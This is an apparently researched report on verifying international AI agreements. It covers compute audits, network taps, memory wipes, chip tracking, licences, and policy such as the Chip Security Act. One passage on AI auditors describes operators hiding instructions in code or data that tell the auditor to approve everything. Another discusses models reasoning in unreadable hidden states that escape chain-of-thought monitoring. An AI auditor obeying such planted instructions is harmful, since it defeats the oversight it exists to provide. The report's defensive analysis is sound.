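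Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the trusted cluster. They let the operator prove cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. But they are very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. In his example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and another 100 chips can prove about 11,000 of them. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That could still be up to nearly five million requests, so the method suits rules against large-scale misuse better than rules against rare, dangerous requests.

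### Investigating a mismatch

An operator fails the audit if it cannot produce a file that matches its hash. If a repeated run gives a different result, the failure is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied, recorded the wrong settings or had a faulty chip.

The parties can narrow down the cause without repeating the whole run. *Verde* deals with two computers that report different results for the same program. A referee finds the training step where their results first differ, then the single operation within that step where the difference begins, and repeats only that operation. In an audit, this would show whether the disagreement began with a rounding difference or with a calculation that is not in the declared code.

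If the clusters in Cankaya's design produce different results, the parties have to find out why before any result leaves the room. The verifier's cluster could also be programmed to cause a mismatch, since even the absence of a result would pass one bit of secret information to the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance how many mismatches they will tolerate.

### Forged training records

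*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting false pieces to fail: faking a proof takes at least as much effort as doing the work. That deters a company that only wants to save money, but a state hiding a training run might accept the extra effort. Some forgeries also need only a few false pieces.

An operator could hide work by joining the records of different training runs and presenting them as one. For example, it could attach the first 60 days of an old run to the last 30 days of a new one, leaving 60 days free for hidden work. If an auditor repeated pieces of the training to check the record, every piece would pass except the one at the join. With 129,600 pieces, an auditor who repeated 300 of them would have a 0.2% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every piece, such as looking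 for an abrupt jump in the parameters between checkpoints.

Operators might also choose the data or the starting parameters so that a short calculation appears to produce a model they trained in another way. Choi and colleagues proposed that the starting parameters and data order be verifiably random, which rules out any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged data order. They also proposed checking whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly saw last, because models briefly predict recent data better than older data. This check could expose an operator that trained on different data from what it declared.

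The data order cannot be random when the model generates its own training data during the run, as it does when developers reward it for solving problems. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated the data, but that test is much less definite.

The code can be dishonest too. A program might be called training code but simply replace the parameters with finished values hidden in the data. The auditor would run the same program, get the same result and find no mismatch. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require the code to have the structure of real training:

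gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the model's parameters at step i, Xᵢ is the data used in that step and L is the model's error. The gradient gᵢ gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and the rule u turns the gradients into changes to the parameters. The auditor runs each part separately, calculates the gradient with its own software and limits u to, say, 10,000 characters, which leaves little room for hidden values. A cheating developer would then have to hide any manipulation in the code that calculates the model's output, so auditors could concentrate on that code.

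An operator could also do its declared work but exaggerate how much computing it took. It might declare the same job several times, or add useless calculations to the code and never run them. Auditors can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be the hardest to counter.

Power meters make forgery harder, because an operator with little unexplained computing cannot have used much to prepare false records. Still, researchers have tested the proposed defences in only a few experiments, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may invent a forgery that passes all of them. The auditor can therefore claim at most the 95% in the sampling formula.

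### Network taps and unreported work

Partial recomputation tests the work an operator has declared, but finding undeclared work requires a separate record of what the chips were doing. A network tap can provide part of that record by capturing the data that passes between chips or servers. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could add taps to any existing AI data centre.

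Taps between individual chips would give the best view, but these links carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology, so the operator would have to modify or replace expensive hardware. The links between servers are easier to tap because they carry less data, roughly 100 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte disk would still fill in about ten seconds, so a tap can keep only random samples or hashes.

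*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator keeps the data and, in Cankaya's wider design, labels each stretch of traffic with the job it came from. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and a trusted cluster repeats the corresponding jobs from their recorded inputs. The output should match the traffic that left the site. Data that no declared job would have produced is evidence of unreported work.

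For inference, the taps can surround a group of a few hundred chips, because most of the data that identifies the work is the text going in and the answers coming out. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the fast links inside it. If the traffic is encrypted, the auditor also needs the keys, which the operator could release inside the trusted cluster.

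A cheat might try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks blocking these channels completely is impractical, but that filters and jamming could keep them below one kilobit per second. At that speed, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A hidden job that sends out only short results would be much harder to stop.

The operator could also keep the hidden model inside the taps and train it between declared jobs. To prevent this, the verifier can order a memory wipe, in which the operator must fill all the site's memory with unpredictable numbers. The verifier then asks for some of the numbers back, allowing too little time to recalculate them. If the operator answers correctly in time, it has almost no room left for a hidden model.

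*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves two problems to other methods: finding undeclared sites, and deciding whether the declared work is allowed.

### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two small companies began testing parts of this system in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in Sheffield, is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. For the recomputation, Amodo uses DiFR, which feeds a recorded answer back into the declared model and checks statistically whether the model would have produced it. DiFR is faster than generating the answer again and tolerates rounding differences.

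Amodo's head calls the project an inference verification pilot, so it does not test the harder task of auditing a training run. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Milton, 2026) suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute could try to fool the system by disguising training as inference. Amodo has announced the pilot's design but no results for the complete system.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* measured how fast an H200 and an ordinary server processor could fill memory. From this it estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, excluding its disks. The disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took an hour and 35 minutes, and filling the 15 terabytes of a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

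These times are too long to stop a determined cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that wipes every few minutes would make secret training at monitored sites infeasible with current methods, because they would erase new checkpoints before the operator could copy them to other servers. Proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computing would have the same effect, as would recomputation precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing traffic available for hidden data. The paper adds that developers could probably find ways around the current prototypes.

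The other company, Lucid Computing, is fitting two servers with a total of 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system should confirm where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they are running. A separate circuit board starts up before each server, checks the server's software and signs its power readings. The chips report the loaded model through built-in security features, and special network cards limit and measure the traffic. Another computer compares all this with the operator's signed description of each job and issues a receipt.

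Lucid has tried to make the test independent. The host institute decides how to attack the system, does not show Lucid the plan beforehand, and will publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers will try to replace the servers' firmware, fake power readings and send data through hidden channels. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. At the 100,000-chip site, a 10% error could conceal about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

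The project runs for 18 months and has no results yet. The first version relies mainly on signed reports from the hardware, and Lucid plans to add recomputation later. The company says nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest part would be installing so many network devices and checking each one.

Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on AI verification, and that all projects together had cost less than £15 million. His company would benefit from more funding, but the pilots also suggest that the field is at an early stage, since neither involves more than a few racks or audits a large training run.

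### Checking a model's architecture

An agreement may restrict the kind of model a party can build as well as the computing it uses. A model's architecture is how many layers of calculation it has, how large they are and how data flows between them. For example, one rule in Cankaya's list of possible agreements would ban advanced models that reason in unreadable internal states.

Most current models work through difficult problems in a written chain of thought, which people or software can read. At each step, the model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, then chooses one token. Only that token goes back to the first layer to start the next step. A model could instead send back the last layer's list of numbers. It could then reason for thousands of steps without writing anything, and nobody knows how to translate such numbers reliably into words.

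An auditor could find the model's size by counting the numbers in its parameter file, and their arrangement usually gives the number and width of the layers. The file does not show how the layers work together, since a program that runs each layer once could have the same parameters as one that loops through them a hundred times. The code shows this, including any connection that carries numbers from the end of one step to the beginning of the next, but the operator may submit code that differs from what it uses.

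An auditor can detect such a substitution from recorded runs. The auditor feeds the text from a real task into the declared model and checks at each point whether the model would have produced the recorded token. If the real system had been passing hidden numbers from step to step, the text alone would not be enough to reproduce its output, and the declared model's tokens would often differ from the recorded ones. Amodo's pilot uses the same kind of replay to check inference. Auditing a declared model this way works only if the auditor can pick from all the runs, so it depends on taps or another complete record.

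Even a model with a permitted architecture can do reasoning that its written text doesn't show, because some of its work happens inside each step. More layers allow more of this hidden reasoning, so the rule would also need to limit the number of layers the model can run before it writes a token. The written text may also be misleading. Cankaya calls a chain of thought monitorable only if the model needs it to do its tasks and it accurately reflects the model's goals and actions. An auditor could test the first condition by deleting or changing the text and seeing whether the model still solves the problem, but could learn almost nothing about the second from the architecture.

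A model's architecture does not show how capable the model is. If a developer trained the same trillion-parameter design on one trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, the architecture would be identical but the model would be far weaker. Later training can make a model much better at programming or biology without changing its structure, and so can the software and tools that the developer connects to it. A small model trained on better data can also outperform an older, larger one. Verifying limits on capability therefore requires testing the finished model with the tools it will use.

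Model architecture is also a trade secret. Most zero-knowledge systems for AI hide the parameters but have to reveal the number and type of layers. Cankaya mentions a newer method that hides everything except the model's approximate size, but it was designed for image-recognition networks. For language models, the auditor would probably have to examine the code inside a trusted cluster and report only whether the code complies.

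### Human auditors, fixed tests and AI auditors

Whoever employs the auditors, someone or something has to examine the secret files and interpret the evidence. Baker and colleagues compare three options for doing this, which differ mainly in how much they reveal and how well they handle unexpected situations.

| Auditor | What leaves the trusted cluster | Can follow up a surprise | Main weakness |
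|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | An agreed result | No | Designers must foresee every trick |
| People | Whatever they see and remember | Yes | They may reveal secrets |
| AI systems | An agreed result | Yes | Operators may manipulate them |

Fixed tests are programs that both sides approve in advance. They suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a file matches its hash or whether a model is on the list of approved ones. The inspected party can read the program to confirm that it will not copy any secrets, but reading it also helps a cheat find a way around the test. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests for experts to check and keeping others secret.

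Human auditors can notice something odd and design a new test to investigate it. But to do so they need to see intermediate results, and they cannot forget what they have learned. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information auditors receive, and mention a proposal to physically isolate volunteers while they work. People would also be too slow for routine checks, since Cankaya expects even sparse sampling to involve millions of jobs a day.

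An AI auditor could investigate as flexibly as a person, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards. Cankaya cites Agentic Witnessing, a system in which a language model reads private files and can give only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries two bits, so a million answers would total 250 kilobytes, a four-millionth of a one-terabyte model. The verifier could not steal the model this way, but it could still learn a short, valuable secret, such as which training method the developer uses. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the possible answers.

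Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI systems would be capable and reliable enough for this job. Manipulation is probably a bigger obstacle now than lack of skill. An operator could hide instructions in its code or data that tell the auditor to approve everything, and if it knew which model the verifier used, it could test those instructions on a copy. The verifier would therefore want to keep its auditor secret, but the operator would want proof that the auditor does only what both sides agreed.

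Developers and safety testers already have a similar problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a talk by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which develops privacy software, describing a solution in which the developer does not show the auditor its model and the auditor does not show the developer its tests, which may contain classified information. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features built into the chips. The developer was cooperating in that pilot, whereas a state under audit might try to break the security of its own chips.

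AI auditors could also re-examine old cases. Because the hashes reveal any later change to the records, the verifier can check them again years later with better software, so a cheater would also have to fool future software. This requires the operator to keep the data for years, including its customers' conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

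## Tracking chips and building limits into them

Audits and power meters cover only the chips a verifier knows about. To find out whether a party has others, the verifier could track every chip from the factory to its destruction, recording who holds it and where at each step. This record is called a chain of custody. Chip makers could also build in functions that report what a chip is doing or stop it from working without permission.

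### Counting chips at the factory

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of proposed AI hardware controls, Ansari (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could work below 14 nanometres that year, when 14-nanometre technology was already several years old. Inspectors could be present at all of these factories.

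Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some of them turn out faulty. If 70% work, the 100,000-chip example needs:

60 × 0.70 = 42 working chips per wafer

100,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 2,400 wafers

Counting wafers is easy, but inspectors also need to know what share of the chips on them work. A factory that made a million working chips and reported a share of 65% instead of 70% could hide about 71,000. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the final tests or see the rejects destroyed. They could also compare the reported number of working chips with deliveries of parts. Each H100 needs five stacks of fast memory, which other companies make, so 71,000 hidden H100s would require more than 350,000 stacks from those suppliers.

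A factory count covers only new production, so chips made before the agreement need a separate inventory. The count also depends on every chip-making party admitting inspectors. If China kept inspectors out, the verifier could count the chips China imports but not the ones it makes.

### Registers, custody and random checks

A register would list each chip's identity, owner and location, and every sale or move until the chip is destroyed. Ansari rates this as achievable in the near term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new research. Anyone can copy a printed serial number, so it would be better to identify each chip by something inside the silicon. This could be a secret key the chip uses to sign messages, or a fingerprint derived from tiny random differences between chips from the same production line. The security of the fingerprint method still needs research.

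Even an accurate factory count can't show who has the chips if the factory doesn't know its real customer. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS, and analysts estimate that over a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips reached China through grey markets. Chips can also be diverted after the first sale. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Customs data can reveal suspicious routes through third countries, but not which chips were in the shipments.

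The verifier can test whether the register is accurate by picking entries at random and asking to see those particular chips. The sampling formula for training records applies here too. If a party with two million registered chips had moved 100,000 of them to an undeclared site, 5% of its entries would be false, and 60 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the undeclared site held only 11,300 Rubin chips, the verifier would need about 530 checks for the same chance. If 100,000 chips were missing from the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, it would need about 600.

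These are small numbers, but the checks have to come at short notice, or the party could return the chosen chips before the inspection. The inspector also has to test each chip's key or fingerprint, so that nobody can present the same chip twice under different numbers. The party could also hide chips by reporting them as broken. If it reported 5% of its two million chips as broken in a year, those chips would be enough for the whole secret programme, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips as well.

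### Measuring location by signal delay

Between physical checks, a verifier could ask the chips where they are. A server at a known location sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

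10 ms × 300 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer because a cheat might send the signal by radio over part of the route. Network detours and the time the chip takes to sign add to the delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

An operator can only delay a chip's reply, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. For a chip that should be in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds is enough to rule out China, since the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within about a millisecond to rule out China. With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each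 one and narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap.

Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could hold the key, so new software might be enough for many existing chips. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions demonstrations of the technique on H100s.

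An operator can fool the server by extracting the chip's key, copying it to an ordinary computer in Singapore and moving the chip to Chengdu. The computer then signs every random number correctly and on time, so the server measures the computer's response time instead of the chip's. Leaving a relay in Singapore to forward the random numbers to the chip would not work, because the signal would still have to travel to Chengdu and back, delaying the reply.

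If every chip has its own key, a cheater would have to extract 100,000 keys to move the chips in the example. Stealing a manufacturer's list would provide all the keys at once, so it is safer for each chip to generate its key internally and for the manufacturer to keep no copy. Even if a cheater obtained the keys, a random physical check could expose the deception, because the inspector would find an ordinary computer where an AI chip should be.

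Chips that do not respond are a more common problem. An undeclared site would stay offline, so the verifier has to treat a missing response as a warning. But chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage or behind a faulty connection. If this happened to 1% of a party's two million chips on a given day, the verifier would have 20,000 cases to explain.

### Secure start-up and attestation

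A chip in the right place can still be used for forbidden work. Most proposals for controlling how chips are used begin with secure start-up. When an H100 starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, carries Nvidia's digital signature. The check relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

Secure start-up proves only that the firmware came from whoever holds the signing key. But other controls depend on it, because altered firmware could falsify logs and counters. It can be defeated by flaws in the approved firmware, a leaked signing key, or a carefully timed voltage disturbance that makes the chip skip the check. An agreement between rival states faces a further problem, because China would hardly accept Nvidia's signature as proof that American chips report accurately, and the United States would not accept Huawei's for Chinese chips.

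Attestation lets a chip report its identity and firmware to a remote verifier in a signed message. The message includes a fresh random number from the verifier so that the operator cannot resend an old one. The H100 can already do this. If the work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter, the message could also identify the program or confirm that a model had passed a particular safety test.

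Proving this about a large training run is much harder. Ansari cites an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues as saying that protected environments on AI chips do not cover work spread over several chips. Nvidia now advertises protection for all 72 chips in a Rubin rack, but the Rubin version of the example has 157 racks.

Protected environments also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version for ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Designers usually do not build these systems to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, because their main customers rent computers in someone else's guarded building. In an AI agreement, the party being checked owns the building and so has physical access to the chips.

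### Usage logs and operation counters

In Shavit's proposal for policing large training runs, the chip's firmware, rather than the operator, saves and hashes the checkpoints. It stores the hashes or sends them to a server that the verifier trusts, and inspectors later compare the logs from a random sample of chips with the declared run. Suppose that at the earlier site with 42% of its chip time unexplained, 42,000 of the 100,000 chips had been running a separate hidden job. A random sample of six chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

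A firmware update might add such logs to existing chips, although the manufacturer would have to write and sign it. The operator could try to cheat by putting a harmless model in the part of memory that the firmware copies and running the forbidden one elsewhere in memory. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem because, even with trustworthy system software, nobody has a tested way to locate the models and data when the operator tries to hide them.

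Counters record less, but their results are easier to interpret. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. A count the verifier could trust would be far better than an estimate from energy use. However, Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, and software with access to the firmware can read and change them. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against a determined cheat. He recommends it mainly for domestic rules with cooperative operators.

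Even an accurate counter does not show what the operations were for. If 100,000 chips each record 10²¹ operations, the total of 10²⁶ could be one forbidden training run or a thousand permitted ones. The verifier would need logs or attestation to tell which chips had been used in the same run.

### Licences that expire

A chip that counts its own work can also limit it by requiring a licence that expires after a set amount of work. In Petrie's design, the chip contains up to 10,000 small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the operator sends it to the licensing authority, and the authority signs it and sends it back. The block checks the signature using a key built permanently into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, refills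 the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the block disables its piece of circuitry and the chip produces errors.

An H100 at 40% utilisation would use up an allowance of 10²¹ operations in about 15 days and then need a new licence. The random number prevents the operator from using an old licence twice. A working chip therefore shows that somebody recently gave permission, but not that the operator is using the chip as promised.

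Petrie's blocks would have to go into new chips. They would take up little space, since each has fewer than 40,000 transistors:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion in an H100 = 0.5%

Ansari doubts that blocks this small would be secure. An attacker with commercially available equipment can work out a circuit's secrets by measuring its power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals use a good deal of chip area to protect against such attacks, and Petrie's transistor budget leaves little room for that protection.

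RAND researchers describe a milder version in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. The 100,000-chip site would then have the capacity of 1,000 H100s. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but those customers have much less reason to break the lock than a state that wants to train a forbidden model.

### Limits on links between chips

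Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so another proposal is to limit these connections instead of counting operations. Each chip could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group, or pod, of approved chips. One version, which grew out of a request for comments by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would restrict traffic outside the pod to less than one gigabyte per second. If the limit held, the verifier would know that nobody could join thousands of small, permitted pods into an ordinary training cluster.

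No current chip has such a limit built in. Parties could restrict the cables and switches around existing chips sooner, but an operator at an undeclared site could replace them. Better training methods may also make the limit ineffective. At one gigabyte per second, sending all the parameters of the trillion-parameter model takes about 17 minutes. That is too slow for training that exchanges data every few seconds, as clusters normally do, but INTELLECT-1, a project that trained a model over the internet, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. According to a study that Ansari cites, companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Link limits therefore look like a poor basis for a long-term agreement.

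### Sealed server enclosures

The remaining option is to leave the AI chip largely as it is and seal it, along with a second processor, in an enclosure that detects intrusion. Petrie and colleagues proposed this design as the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). The second processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out, and encrypts what leaves. If somebody opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

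FlexHEG could in principle prove more than any other control on this list. The guarding processor could count the operations in a training run without double-counting, record hashes of the training data, and enforce licences. Because it monitors all the chip's work, it could also support a negative claim, such as that the chip was never used to train a model on a certain kind of data.

Nobody has built such a system for a frontier data centre. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the first ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years to develop. The guarding processor also has to keep up with an AI chip's enormous data traffic, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. A flaw in this processor would undermine every guarantee the system provides.

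Maintenance may be just as awkward, because a site with 100,000 chips needs frequent repairs by hand. If a repair meant breaking a seal, an inspector would have to be present. Otherwise, the operator would soon have many opened enclosures that it could attribute to repairs, and tampering would be hard to detect.

### Inside the chip or beside it

Secure start-up, attestation and built-in counters are functions of the AI chip, while sealed enclosures, power meters and network taps are separate devices that the parties install around it. Baker and colleagues think that functions inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they measure the work most directly. But insecure chips might need replacing, and one of the parties probably controls the company that made them.

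A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip, and experts from both sides can design and examine it together. Some versions would fit existing servers, though the strongest would require new hardware around the chip. The verifier would have to scan the circuits of sample chips and confirm that they match the published design to trust functions inside a chip as much. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as another unsolved problem. For an agreement between rivals that has to start soon, separate devices look more promising than functions built into the chip.

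Neither kind has to be unbreakable. Ansari distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies that want to avoid licence fees will mostly look for mistakes in software. Better-funded groups can add physical attacks on selected chips. States can open a chip in a specialised laboratory and change its circuits with a beam of ions, but only one chip at a time. A laboratory that altered ten chips a day would need 27 years for 100,000 H100s, but only about three years for the 11,300 Rubin chips that could replace them. The protection therefore gets weaker as chips become more powerful.

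A better option for states is to plant a weakness in every chip during design or manufacture. Ansari recommends that an agreement aim for evidence of tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with its seals on nuclear material. Inspectors would cut open a random sample of chips and look for alterations. This should work against chips altered one by one, but a weakness in the original design would look the same in every sample.

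### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates how close each is to practical use. Some appear at more than one level because they have simple and advanced versions.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Power monitoring, trade data, physical inspections, export controls |
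| Near term | Software location checks, chip registers, commercial attestation |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | Link limits inside chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. A government that regulates its own companies can use billing records, inspections and the threat of prosecution. Rival states need proof that stays reliable even if the chips' owner tries to tamper with it, and the counters, training proofs and built-in enforcement that could provide such proof are still at the research stage.

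The ratings summarise published research from 2022 to 2026, not new tests, and some are already out of date. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data, but experiments by Kimpson and colleagues have begun to fill that gap. A rating of "deployable" may also assume a cooperative operator, as it does for software that distinguishes training from other work.

Time is the tighter constraint. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China and others may make far more of their own advanced chips, which would reduce the influence of the few companies that could build in controls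 today.

The four-year estimate for adoption may be too pessimistic, because new chips are so much faster that they soon provide most of the world's computing power. But old chips keep working, and 100,000 H100s would still be enough for the secret run.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking for reasons unrelated to any treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for it on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills in early December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

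On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill that would make businesses track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days of the release, but the bill was not yet law.

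The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, and estimates that BIS would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The department could choose audits alone. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. If audits were annual, a company could lend its chips to a secret 90-day run and have them back before the next audit.

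The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

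The Act's requirement covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would provide no information about the chips in American data centres. China would need that information before it could accept the same tracking on its own territory under an AI agreement.

### Nvidia's software and China's suspicions

NVIDIA announced software in December 2025 that lets data centre operators monitor their chips, and later released it as Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server reports the chips' condition. NVIDIA says a display groups the chips by physical or cloud location and checks their integrity through attestation. The company told the technology site Wccftech that the software can indicate the country in which a chip is running.

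Operators choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would leave it out. To verify an agreement, it would have to be compulsory, and operators would have to be unable to remove it or forge its reports. For an agreement, it is mainly useful as evidence that location checks can run on large numbers of existing chips.

China has treated the prospect of built-in tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied the allegation and adopted the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A year later Beijing objected to the Chip Security Act and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces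 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Supporters of the Act reply that tracking a chip is different from controlling it remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill explicitly rules out any requirement for a kill switch. But Foster's original plan, which Reuters described in May 2025, was also to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced chips. The Chinese government may therefore give little weight to assurances that the current Act doesn't require a kill switch.

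### Who could switch the chips off

A remote off-switch could let a verifier stop a forbidden training run instead of only reporting it, but whoever controls the switch could also use it for other purposes. A government could threaten to shut down a rival's AI systems during a trade dispute or at the start of a war. Hackers who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to cheats, and an attack on the licensing system could stop honest users' chips everywhere. Ansari considers remote shut-off politically speculative for this reason, even though the engineering looks possible, and notes that the IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear facilities.

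The usual reply is to divide control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence should need signatures from all or most of a defined group of governments, and Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. The protection this gives depends on what the signatures authorise. If a licence needs k signatures from n governments, any n − k + 1 of them can shut the chips down by refusing to sign. With five governments and a rule that all must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down alone. If three signatures are enough, three governments must refuse in order to stop the chips, but a government that is cheating can keep its own chips running if two others sign with it.

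The parties could instead let chips run by default and require signatures for an order to stop. No single government could then cause a shutdown, but the order would have to reach the chips, and the operator of a secret site could disconnect them. Expiring licences avoid this weakness because a disconnected chip eventually stops by itself. However, the chips of operators who comply would also stop if their licences were not renewed, which could endanger people who depend on them.

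No prototype of shared control exists. Ansari lists several unanswered questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they store their keys and what happens when one of them does not respond. A longer licence would give governments more time to settle a dispute, but it would give a cheating party the same extra time. The arrangement also works only if the chip has no other off-switch, which again requires trusting the manufacturer.

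The parties to an agreement do not need remote shut-off to verify compliance. Registers, location checks, logs and counters can all provide evidence, and the parties could leave it to governments to respond to violations.

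## Combining the checks and acting on what they show

None of the three types of checks can detect every way of breaking an agreement. The table compares what each could reveal about the main kinds of violation.

| Violation | Energy monitoring, including satellites | Compute audits | Chip tracking and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | Cooling equipment, heat, unexplained load | Nothing, since auditors visit only declared sites | Chips that are missing or do not respond |
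| Undeclared work at a declared site | Servers busy when they should be idle | Unexplained chip time or network traffic | Operation counts or logs that exceed the declaration |
| False description of declared work | A power pattern that does not fit | A rerun with a different result | Attestation of a different program |
| Forbidden work, truthfully declared | Almost nothing | Failed tests of the model, data or code | No direct evidence, but the authority can refuse a licence |
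| Chips diverted before registration | Nothing until they draw power | Nothing | Gaps in factory counts, parts deliveries or customs records |

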